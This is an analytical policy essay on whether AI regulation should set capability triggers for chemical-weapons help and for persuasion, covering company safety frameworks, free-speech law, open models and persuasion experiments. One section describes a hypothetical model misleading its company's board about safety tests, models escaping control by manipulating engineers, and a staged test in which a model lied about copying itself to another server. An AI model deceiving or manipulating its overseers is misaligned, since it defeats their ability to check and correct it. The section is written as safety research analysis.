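A penalty deters a crime if the criminal expects to lose more from the crime than he gains. Take a swindler who earns $50,000 from each fraud. If the police catch him one time in ten and a court fines him $1 million, each fraud costs him $100,000 on average, and he is better off stopping. If they catch him one time in fifty, the average cost is $20,000 and the fraud is profitable. No fine or prison sentence can deter someone who expects to die in his own attack.

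The strongest argument for covering chemical weapons is that punishment after an attack may not deter the attacker and cannot bring back the victims. The law can also punish preparation, but the police have to discover it first.

Many of those who would use a persuasive model on a large scale are easier to deter than a chemical attacker. Political parties, advertisers and insurance companies are identifiable, have money and reputations to lose, and want to keep operating. Foreign governments and anonymous fraud rings are closer to the chemical attacker, since they can reasonably expect to escape punishment. Even a large fine does little to deter manipulation that people do not notice, because they will not complain about it.

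Victims could also sue the developer, which would give it a reason to be careful even without a capability trigger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* doubts that existing liability law is suited to this. Harm is difficult to trace to a particular design choice, and responsibility is divided among the developer, the firm that built the product, the firm that runs it and the user. Some experts still expect liability to do much to make developers careful. But even better law could not make liability fully effective against extreme harm, because a developer might be unable to pay damages of hundreds of billions of dollars.

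### Who can act at the source

Very few companies train models at the frontier. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led its drafting said they had written this part of the Code of Practice for about 5 to 15 companies. These companies have access that nobody else has, so they can test a model halfway through training, examine it with its safeguards switched off, and change how they train it if they dislike the results. Shevlane and colleagues see no substitute for testing inside the company, but they also want independent auditors and suggest that regulators could set a minimum testing period before release.

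One reason proponents prefer law to promises is that a company that delays a model for extra testing can lose customers to one that does not. Google makes the related point in its framework that some of its safeguards will protect society only if all relevant developers provide similar protection.

A developer can aim its chemical weapons safeguards at a fairly small set of requests without affecting most chemistry lessons, but it cannot do this so easily for persuasion. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that the same copywriting skill can produce a company's internal newsletter or propaganda, and that the difference may lie entirely in circumstances the developer cannot see. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, measures against manipulation would probably make models worse at teaching, emotional support and selling.

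Others besides the developer can also stop a persuasion campaign. A propagandist needs to reach an audience, which often costs more than producing the message, and this gives social media companies and broadcasters a chance to step in. They can't do so when a chatbot manipulates someone in a private conversation, because only the companies that run the chatbot and the model behind it are likely to see what it wrote.

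### How much harm, and how much proof

Shevlane and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb for where the duties should start, that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, "assuming misuse and/or misalignment". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The tester can therefore assume that somebody wants to poison a crowd or rig a referendum, and check whether the model would be enough, without estimating how many such people there are.

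Chemical attacks may never kill as many people as Shevlane and colleagues have in mind when they describe extreme harm. Persuasion can meet their definition without any deaths, since they also count severe disruption of the social and political order, such as a significant erosion of public debate or the disempowerment of whole populations. Yet they leave out "structural risks", which depend especially heavily on how an AI system interacts with larger social, political and economic forces, because testing a model reveals less about them. The erosion of public debate looks like such a risk, so the paper excludes much of what would cause a harm it counts as extreme.

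Proponents also have to explain why governments should act before anyone has demonstrated the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which makes no policy recommendations, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed. Waiting has become riskier because the best models improve from month to month, while major laws usually take years. The European Commission's Code invokes the precautionary principle where data are too poor for a complete assessment.

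Waiting for proof of harm is generally riskier with chemical weapons than with persuasion. With chemical weapons, the first clear proof might be an attack that kills many people. Harm from persuasion would more often build up through smaller cases, which researchers could study and governments could respond to before the harm became severe. A close referendum would be an exception, because persuasion could change the result and the country might not vote again for decades.

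### Why proponents call it targeted

A rule based on the potential for severe harm exempts most AI, including narrow systems and general-purpose models too weak to be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues propose exempting models trained with less than a set amount of computation, perhaps 10²⁶ operations, which cost around $100 million at 2023 prices. University laboratories and small firms would then know in advance that the rules did not apply to them. They would also reserve licensing for the riskiest activities, and the paper says that requiring licences for the models of 2023 could have been too burdensome.

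Even for a model that a developer does have to assess, the result may be that nothing happens. The paper gives four examples:

- A chatbot answers primary-school questions about biology. It needs no extra restrictions.
- An assistant reads and combines scientific literature as well as a person but has no new ideas. The developer watches it carefully, for perhaps 12 months, and keeps the weights from high-risk parties.
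- An assistant helps to create vaccines but could also help someone get around them. The developer releases it with safeguards, such as checks on who the users are.
- An assistant could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture. The developer does not release it and considers deleting it.

All four come from biology. A similar scale for chemistry is easy to imagine, with less harm at the top. It is hard to say where the lowest category would end for persuasion, because any model that writes well persuades people to some extent. Anderljung and colleagues worry that regulators will define dangerous abilities increasingly broadly, and persuasion seems to leave the most room for that.

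### Why capability has the last word

Proponents accept training computation as a first filter but not as the final test, because a fixed threshold becomes less suitable in two ways as the technology improves. Developers learn to get more out of the same computation, so models below the threshold become more dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold by a formula as models' test scores improve. As training budgets grow, more models also exceed the threshold, including many that are no longer among the most advanced. The experts who drafted the European Commission's Code cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to consider raising the threshold and to explore ones based on capabilities.

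Regulators also can't tell from the amount of computation used in training which danger to prepare for. Two developers might use the same amount, one to train a model on scientific papers and the other to train a model on records of whether its users changed their minds. A regulator would have to test the models to find out that the first needs chemical safeguards more urgently and the second needs a closer look at manipulation.

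Some of Anderljung's co-authors would still prefer to define the regulated models by whether they push the frontier of general ability. A definition based on danger requires someone to judge how dangerous a model might be before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it. Tests of single abilities can also miss dangers that arise from a combination of abilities. Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest scenarios to involve several abilities at once, and *ANCHOR* (2026), a study of whether AI agents will help malicious users, criticizes earlier evaluations for testing abilities in isolation.

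### A model that persuades its overseers

A capability trigger relies on the engineers who run the tests, the executives who read the results and the officials who check them. A model that could sway these people could weaken every other safeguard, including those against chemical weapons. Suppose a company asks a model to summarise its own safety tests for the board. The model plays down one bad result and stresses how many patients are waiting for medicines it could help to find. The board then approves the release, without any outsider having misused the model.

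This concern comes mainly from researchers who worry about misalignment, including Shevlane and colleagues. They mention "suborning an engineer", or getting an employee to help, as one way a model might escape its developer's control, and they want developers to monitor their own models for manipulative behaviour. Anderljung and colleagues list evading human control through deception as a dangerous ability in its own right. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the Shevlane paper, later chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which also mentions that manipulation could help AI systems evade oversight.

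The evidence in that report comes from staged tests. In one, researchers told Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 to defend its goal no matter what, then showed it messages suggesting it would be shut down and replaced. When the supposed managers asked how a copy of it had reached another server, the model replied that it did not know. In a study of sabotage, a model raised the error rate of 108 participants by 40 percentage points in half an hour, though the study did not compare it with a human saboteur. Neither result shows whether a model would mislead its overseers unprompted. In February 2026 the report concluded that systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, although they were improving in relevant areas.

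If the concern is justified, persuasion deserves a trigger even if no model ever swings an election. The threshold would then have to measure whether a model can talk trained, wary staff into lowering a safeguard. Google's manipulation threshold covers people who misuse a model against others, so it is not designed for this. Google deals with misaligned models separately, and one level there concerns stealth and situational awareness, including a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested.

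## The case for covering chemical weapons but not persuasion

Some supporters of capability triggers for weapons don't want them for persuasion. California, New York and Anthropic all leave persuasion out. OpenAI is the most useful example of this view because it tracked persuasion as a catastrophic risk for sixteen months and then gave reasons for stopping.

### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. It tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion, and models that act on their own. For persuasion, OpenAI (2023) was mainly worried that a model could produce anything up to its own level of skill with almost no human work. Strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of effort, such as a one-to-one conversation with a voter or a polished podcast.

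The framework graded a model's persuasive ability by comparing it with human efforts:

- **Low:** a low-quality article
- **Medium:** typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person
- **High:** a "country-wide change agent", who could dramatically affect an election
- **Critical:** content that could convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest.

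OpenAI promised to release a model only if its risk was medium or lower once safeguards were in place. Under that promise, OpenAI would have withheld a model that could swing a national election until it had reduced the risk to that level.

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It also lists "research categories", which are dangers that might qualify for tracking later. Nuclear and radiological weapons moved to that second list, but persuasion is on neither. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) said the company would address persuasion through its Model Spec (its published rules for model behaviour), limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of misuse.

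OpenAI gave two reasons for leaving persuasion out of its framework. The first was that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. It pointed to its work with C2PA, an industry group that develops ways to record where digital content came from, and to its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California. The second was that persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria, though OpenAI did not say which criterion it failed to meet.

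In 2023 OpenAI counted tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information) as tests of persuasion. The 2025 version of its framework instead mentions social engineering under "long-range autonomy" and deception under "undermining safeguards", both of which are research categories. So OpenAI still studies whether a model could trick the people who oversee it, but it no longer sets a level for a model that people could use to sway the public.

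Experts disagreed about the change. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quoted Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who called the change a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their models were "inching up" on them. A safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously, thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle persuasion. He said the risk was hard to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than the risk that a model helps with a chemical attack.

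### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Help with chemical weapons and persuasion meet some of these criteria about equally well but differ greatly on others.

The plausibility criterion requires an identifiable path from a capability to severe harm. The path for chemical weapons is short, since a model coaches a novice who then carries out an attack. The path for persuasion is longer and could fail at more points, because it depends on the decisions of many other people. A party uses a model on millions of voters, enough of them change their minds, and the government they elect does something disastrous. Both capabilities still meet the criterion, because it requires only that a path can be identified, and OpenAI itself had sketched one for persuasion in 2023.

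A risk is measurable if tests can "closely track the potential for the severe harm". In chemistry, testers can set harmless tasks that resemble the difficult parts of making a weapon. With persuasion, testers can easily find out whether a conversation changed somebody's opinion, but it is much harder to work out from that whether a model could change the result of an election. Chemical risk is therefore easier to measure, though OpenAI makes little use of this advantage, since it judges chemical ability mainly from biological tests.

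OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, better separates chemical weapons from persuasion. A rigged referendum that killed nobody would not qualify, however badly it damaged the country's democracy, unless it also caused enormous economic losses. Fraud could qualify in principle, since a model that tricked 100 million people out of $2,000 each would do $200 billion of damage. But deaths and dollars are poor measures of most of the harms people fear from persuasion. OpenAI referred to its "specific definition" of severe harms when it explained why it had removed persuasion, so it may have had this criterion in mind.

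Chemical weapons also fit imperfectly among the tracked categories. In the same revision, OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to the research list, partly because the material and equipment are so hard to get and partly because fully studying the subject requires classified information. Chemical attackers also have trouble getting materials, though less. OpenAI would have a weaker case for tracking chemistry on its own than it has for biology.

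The "net new" criterion excludes harm that the same people could already have caused, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI. Governments could make chemical weapons long before 2021, but an untrained person working alone would have struggled, so a model that enabled him to make one would change who can attack. Propaganda also long predates AI, but OpenAI argued in 2023 that models make skilled persuasion almost free. That would change its cost and scale, so persuasion seems to meet the criterion at least as well as chemical weapons do.

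Chemical weapons and persuasion differ most clearly on the last criterion, which requires that people feel the harm at once or that there be no feasible way to repair it. A chemical attack meets both conditions. Opinions usually change gradually, and a voter who believes a false story may hear the correction a month later.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, found in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that only the criterion of whether a harm can be remedied could technically explain the exclusion of persuasion. He accepts that there is less need to prepare in advance for a harm that people can deal with after it starts. But he doubts that persuasion would stay reversible as models improve, because the people it had persuaded would not want to reverse it. They might not even see a problem, since a model that could talk people into almost anything could also convince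 them that it was not especially persuasive.

This is a good objection. After a chemical attack, the survivors and the police still know that something terrible has happened, whereas successful manipulation weakens the judgement people need to notice and correct it. The strength of the objection depends on how persuasive the model is, and it is convincing for a model at the old Critical level. Mowshowitz thinks the trouble would start well below that, but he does not show where, and he had rated the persuasion risk of an OpenAI model of late 2023 as low. Ordinary argument may be enough against a model that moves opinions a little, in a country where the other side has the same tool.

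### Persuasion as lawful speech

Democracies protect the right of candidates, charities, advertisers and preachers to try to change people's minds, but there is no similar right to poison people. A safeguard that made a model less persuasive would take away help with things that people are free to do. It could also do harm by preventing useful persuasion. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories.

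In the United States, there is also a constitutional argument for leaving persuasion out, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that it should generally protect what a language model writes. The model has no rights of its own, but its users have a right to speak with its help and to read what it produces, and the company that built it may have rights as well. If they are correct, a law that forced developers to make their models less convincing about politics would restrict lawful speech because it persuades people.

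Even a trigger limited to manipulation would raise some free-speech problems. The government can punish fraud, but the Supreme Court has protected some lies that are not told for gain. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), it struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. A legislature would have more freedom to act against a model that cheats pensioners than against one that exaggerates on behalf of a candidate.

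The free-speech argument has three replies, but none refutes it. One is that courts may not accept that a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined to treat a companion chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage of the case.

How easily a law on persuasion could be defended in court also depends heavily on the duty it imposes. A law that only required developers to test their models and report the results would not restrict any message, although courts sometimes object to forced disclosure too. A law that required a model to refuse to draft a legal campaign speech would be much harder to defend.

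The third reply is that chemical instructions are also speech. Federal law makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a violent crime or knows that the student plans to use it for one. A developer seldom knows what its users plan to do, so a duty to block such instructions goes further than the existing crime. The duty is easier to justify than a similar one for persuasion because the danger is far greater and the rule affects few lawful conversations.

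The First Amendment does not bind private companies, so OpenAI can forbid political campaigns from using its products, but a state that ordered it to do so would probably be sued. This is some reason to handle persuasion through company rules, though a weaker one if companies won't enforce rules that drive away customers.

### Slow harm and society's defences

OpenAI's other reason, that society has to deal with persuasion, fits the view that harm from persuasion builds slowly. Journalists can expose a persuasion campaign, opponents can answer it, and voters get another election, but none of this protects people from a chemical weapon.

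These defences protect some people less than others. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology policy, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI's decision "ignores context", because persuasion may be extremely dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. A government that controls the press can use a persuasive model on its citizens with little risk of being publicly corrected. A child who confides in a chatbot every night does so in private, where other people are unlikely to hear and dispute what it says.

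Records of where content came from, which OpenAI offered as an example of a wider solution, can show a voter that a machine made a video but not whether the argument in it is honest. They are also of little use to somebody who already knows he is talking to a chatbot. Mowshowitz agrees that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but he does not think society could cope with a model at the old Critical level even with advance warning, and he would not leave the High level to society either.

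Monitoring after release shows what people actually do with a model, which developers can only guess at when they test it before release. But a company can monitor a model only while it controls access to it. It also detects a campaign only after the campaign has begun, which may be too late if the vote is only days away.

Google reached a different conclusion from similar premises. On 22 September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, announced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. They said it built on Google's research into how generative AI manipulates people. Google accepts that the harm is slower and that society has defences, and therefore calls for lighter security, but it still covers manipulation.

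The two companies also differ on what counts as severe harm and what they can test. Google does not define severe harm by a number of deaths or dollars, so it does not have to measure damage to an election in either. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* quoted a Google DeepMind representative as saying that the company had developed new evaluations of manipulation, including studies with human participants. This weakens the claim that a developer can do nothing useful before release, though it does not prove that such studies can predict large-scale harm. Google has been more cautious about a lower, "tracked" level for manipulation, saying only that it may add such levels for other risks as its understanding develops.

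European officials faced the same choice. In April 2025, according to Goldman and Kahn, some members of the European Parliament worried that the latest draft of the Code of Practice had made it voluntary to consider whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. The final Code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation.

### OpenAI's position since the removal

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 covers persuasion again, with influence operations and election interference as examples of harmful manipulation. But OpenAI still treats manipulation much more lightly than chemical weapons. It estimates the severity and probability of harm for CBRN, cyberattacks and loss of control, but says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. It prefers to monitor for manipulation after release, much as it said in April 2025.

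OpenAI's rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, announced in August 2026, seems unlikely to change this. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* lists no changes concerning persuasion, and OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early October 2026. Until it does, a model as persuasive as the "country-wide change agent" described in 2023 would need no safeguards under the framework for its persuasiveness, though OpenAI would still have to assess it for the European Commission.

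## The case for regulating uses and harms instead of capabilities

OpenAI and Google disagree about which capabilities should trigger duties, while other critics reject capability triggers altogether, for chemical weapons as well as persuasion. These critics want the law to regulate how people use models and the later steps towards harm, such as buying materials or contacting victims. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They would regulate AI mainly where people use it, but would still require developers to be open about their models.

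Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who has co-founded several AI companies, compares models to people. In *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Stoica (2026) writes that everyone is capable of crime, but governments punish the act and not the ability. He argues that whatever is illegal for a human should stay illegal when AI does it or enables it, and that regulation should go no further. The comparison is loose, because the duties a capability trigger imposes are closer to a driving test than to imprisonment. Stoica also accepts testing before release as a baseline.

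### One ability, good and bad uses

Talking people out of conspiracy theories is one of the best-documented good uses that a limit on persuasion could weaken. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports two experiments in which people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. Participants described the theory and the evidence that had convinced them, and the model then answered that evidence over three rounds. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated.

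The conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20 per cent on average, so someone who started at 80 on the 100-point scale would typically end near 64. The effect was still present two months later. In *Kako razbiti teorije zarote*, a Slovene edition of their account for general readers, the researchers say the conversations took 8.4 minutes on average and about a quarter of participants stopped believing the theory. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker judged that 99.2 per cent of the claims they checked were true.

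In 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, warned readers in Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the authors had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The corrected data, which the authors deposited in September 2026, leave 2,044 people in the main analyses and the reduction at about 20 per cent. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist who was not an author, said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments. The finding therefore looks sound but modest. Most participants still believed the theory afterwards, as the psychologist Robbie Sutton pointed out in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*.

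*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023), by Daniil Boiko, Robert MacKnight, Ben Kline and Gabe Gomes, describes Coscientist, a system built on GPT-4 that read technical documentation, planned experiments and ran them on laboratory robots. It carried out types of reaction that drug companies use routinely. Anderljung and colleagues had cited an early account of the same system as a warning about chemical weapons. The chemistry skills that worry governments are hard to separate from those that save medicinal chemists time.

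A capability trigger would not forbid any of this research, but it could make it harder. A chemist might face refusals, identity checks or a long wait for a new model. Researchers who study harmful persuasion need a model that will attempt it, and a well-guarded model will refuse. Companies that screen orders for dangerous compounds have the same difficulty, because they need software that recognises those compounds.

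Proponents of triggers can reply that a safeguard can weaken bad uses more than good ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran the debunking experiment in both directions, with Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. An ordinary version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when the researchers told it to argue for the theory and lowered belief by 12.9 points when they told it to argue against. When they also told it to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by 4.6 points and lowered it by 11.0.

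That result weakens the claim that developers must choose between a persuasive model and a safe one. But the instruction offers no protection when someone runs a model without it, and the researchers present it only as a proof of concept. GPT-4o's existing safeguards had made almost no difference, although a newer model, GPT-5.2, nearly always refused to promote the theories.

### What the developer cannot see

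Whether a request is dangerous often depends on facts outside the conversation. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a criminal who searches social media for a company's employees, picks one who has revealed a lot about himself, and asks a model to write a persuasive email to that employee. The model receives only the last request, which looks the same as a salesman's. The developer can either block such requests, which takes a useful tool away from honest users, or allow them, in which case the safeguard doesn't stop the criminal. They conclude that better training cannot solve this, because the missing information is in the criminal's own software and plans.

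The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has banned fake product reviews without targeting the companies that make language models. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* supports that choice because a model has no obvious way to tell a spammer from a real customer who wants help with a review.

The case for regulating uses instead of capabilities is weaker for chemical weapons, because hardly anyone has an innocent reason to ask how to poison a crowd. A careful attacker could split that request into harmless-looking questions, but a developer that runs its own model can see all the questions from one account and may notice the pattern. Developers can also test what a model can do without knowing what any user intends.

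Stoica adds that testers cannot foresee every tool a model will use or every place it will work. Lawmakers cannot foresee every use either. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a witness told Canadian parliamentarians that nobody can count the applications of a system like ChatGPT, and that policing them one by one is a "losing game of whac-a-mole" for the more extreme risks. The difficulty of prediction is a good reason to keep monitoring a model after release, but not much of a reason to skip testing it beforehand.

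### Older and openly released models

Safeguards on a new model achieve little if an attacker can download another model that is nearly as good. This is the marginal-risk objection, and it rests largely on work by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They say that anyone who calls an openly released model dangerous should do six things:

- identify the threat, including who would attack and with what resources
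- describe the risk that exists without open models
- describe the defences that exist already
- show what open models add to the risk
- consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition
- state the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. The studies covered disinformation and biological weapons, among other subjects, but not chemical weapons. The researchers then worked through two examples. They judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce and defending against them seemed hard.

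Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete study does not show that the risk is low. They also say their framework does not cover unknown dangers and is not enough on its own for deciding whether to release a model, because it does not weigh benefits against risks. Their judgements date from February 2024, when models were far weaker.

Kapoor and Narayanan updated the objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. To keep an ability scarce for longer, a government would have to restrict open models, and perhaps also paid access to closed ones and the movement of researchers between countries. They ask supporters of such restrictions how far they would go.

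The best reply starts from the fact, accepted by both sides, that nobody can recall published weights. A developer has only one chance to find a dangerous ability before it becomes permanent, so the case for testing before release is stronger for open models than for closed ones. Comparing each model only with the last open one also lets small increases in dangerous abilities build up without any developer being responsible.

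This reply works only for developers whom the law can reach. California, for example, has little power over a foreign laboratory that posts its model weights online and sells nothing in the state. A trigger at best gains time against such a laboratory. That still has some value, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders longer to prepare.

### Acting closer to the harm

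If a dangerous ability will spread anyway, it makes sense to strengthen the defences that work whatever tool the attacker uses. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the best protection against fraudulent email is filters, safer browsers and staff training, rather than limits on what models write. They make the same argument about biological weapons. Information about these weapons is already online, so controls on materials and equipment protect people whether an attacker learned from a website or a chatbot. The argument also applies to chemical weapons, where materials are a larger part of what an attacker lacks.

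American lawmakers faced a similar choice in 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing. Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version Congress eventually passed regulated conduct instead of information. It applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime with their instructions, as Kapoor and Narayanan recount.

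The threat of punishment does not deter an attacker who expects to die in the attack or avoid being caught. Advocates of rules on use answer that controls on materials do not depend on fear of punishment, since a supplier who refuses to sell a chemical stops that attacker as effectively as any other.

But controls let more attacks through when more people know enough to attempt one. Suppose that controls stop nine out of ten such people. If ten people a decade reach that point, one attack gets through. If a model raises that number to thirty, three get through, although the controls work as well as before. A safeguard on the model that keeps even half of the additional twenty from reaching that point prevents one of the three attacks.

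The two kinds of defence complement each other, but a government short of money or attention still has to decide which to strengthen first. Kapoor and Narayanan would start with materials, platforms and early warning systems, because these also help against attackers who don't use AI. They admit that the United States has done this badly, since it requires many agencies and Congress to act together. A duty on a few developers is easier to impose. That makes it tempting to impose one instead of building better defences, but it is also useful while those defences are missing.

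### Who can afford the rules

Large companies can pay lawyers and testers more easily than small ones. Perault (2025) argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that rules on models will therefore leave consumers with fewer products to choose from. He was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and so would gain from lighter rules, but the argument does not depend on its source. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2024) quotes, similarly argued that if the makers of general-purpose tools are liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will be able to make those tools.

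California's revenue threshold answers much of this objection, because it exempts start-ups from most of the duties. A proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would go further by regulating large AI developers as companies, much as American law regulates insurers, instead of regulating models or uses.

An exemption for small developers does not protect small firms that depend on large developers' models. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Llama 2, an open model from Meta, would have cost about $6 million at February 2024 prices. Many firms that could never spend that much can adapt a free model and run it on their own machines, so a hospital's records, for instance, never leave the building. If a trigger leads a large developer to keep its weights private, these firms lose access to the model even though the law does not cover them. They would also have to rely on the same few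 suppliers, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a flaw in one widely used model can affect everything built on it.

The effect on small firms depends on how many models a trigger keeps from open release. If it blocked one or two a year, small firms could keep using slightly older models. A threshold for persuasion in general could block far more.

### Two cases under a rule on uses

Suppose an American company sells a worthless supplement to people with cancer. It uses a chatbot to cite invented clinical trials, tell frightened patients that the offer ends tonight, and write 5,000 fake reviews. Laws against fraud and fake reviews cover all of this, whichever model the company uses. In the EU, Article 5 of the AI Act could also apply. Regulators can fine the company and recover some of the patients' money.

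A capability trigger designed for severe harm might never apply to one dishonest seller, who does far too little damage. Rules on use are plainly the better tool in this case. They would be less effective if people ran the same scheme from abroad and changed the company's name every month, and they would not require the model's developer to watch for such schemes.

A man who plans to poison passengers at a railway station might spend six weeks asking a model to explain what he does not understand. Preparing the attack is already a crime, so police can arrest him before anyone is hurt if a supplier reports a strange order or a relative calls them. If nobody notices, a rule limited to uses takes effect after people have died, when there may be nobody left to punish.

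Such a rule would not require the developer to refuse his questions or watch for them, even though the company running the model may be the first outsider able to see what he intends. A capability trigger could require both. If he had downloaded an open model and run it at home, his conversations would stay hidden under either rule, and stopping him would depend on the people who sell the materials and the people who know him.

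## How strongly language models persuade

Whether persuasion should be a capability trigger depends partly on how persuasive models already are. Experiments have measured this fairly clearly in one setting, text conversations with paid participants. In those conversations, leading models of 2025 and early 2026 changed people's opinions more than champion debaters and professional fundraisers did. Most of the change had disappeared when researchers asked the same people again five to ten months later.

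Earlier results were mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) describes some studies in which models matched or beat human persuaders and others in which they did worse, and attributes much of the variation to context. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 was more likely than people to increase agreement in live conversations. But the people it was compared with were recruited online and had no particular skill at persuasion and little reason to try hard.

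### Measuring a change of mind

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with skilled persuaders who had a reason to try. The team, from Oxford, Stanford, the London School of Economics and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, filing their plans before collecting data so that they could not quietly choose the most flattering analysis afterwards.

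In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. Software randomly assigned each participant to a persuading model, a human persuader or a control conversation with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. The persuading models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All had instructions to argue with facts and evidence.

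The control conversation is needed because ratings drift even when nobody argues. Suppose, with invented figures, that the average rating rises from 45 to 59.5 among people a model tries to persuade, and from 47 to 48.5 in the control group. Simple subtraction puts the effect at 13 points, which is the first group's rise of 14.5 minus the control group's 1.5.

Hackenburg and colleagues use a regression instead, which compares the final ratings after allowing for where people started. If people who start one point higher tend to finish 0.9 points higher, the calculation is:

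effect = (59.5 − 48.5) − 0.9 × (45 − 47) = 12.8 points

If a human persuader has an effect of 8 points by the same method, the model's effect is 4.8 points larger. The actual analysis also adjusts for the policy, the number of earlier conversations a participant has had, and differences among individual persuaders and among participants.

An effect of 12.8 percentage points is an average shift in opinion, not the share of people who changed sides. Everyone may have moved by about 13 points, or a quarter of them may have moved by about 50 and the rest not at all.

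### Models against skilled people

The human opponents ranged from ordinary people to world champions. To find talented amateurs, the researchers ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies for everyone, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation. The researchers also hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

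| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect against the control (points) | The models' lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best of the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models' lead over the debaters has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.1 to 6.1 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The highest individual estimate among the 275 laypeople and debaters was 4 points below the models' average. The models led on all ten policies. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

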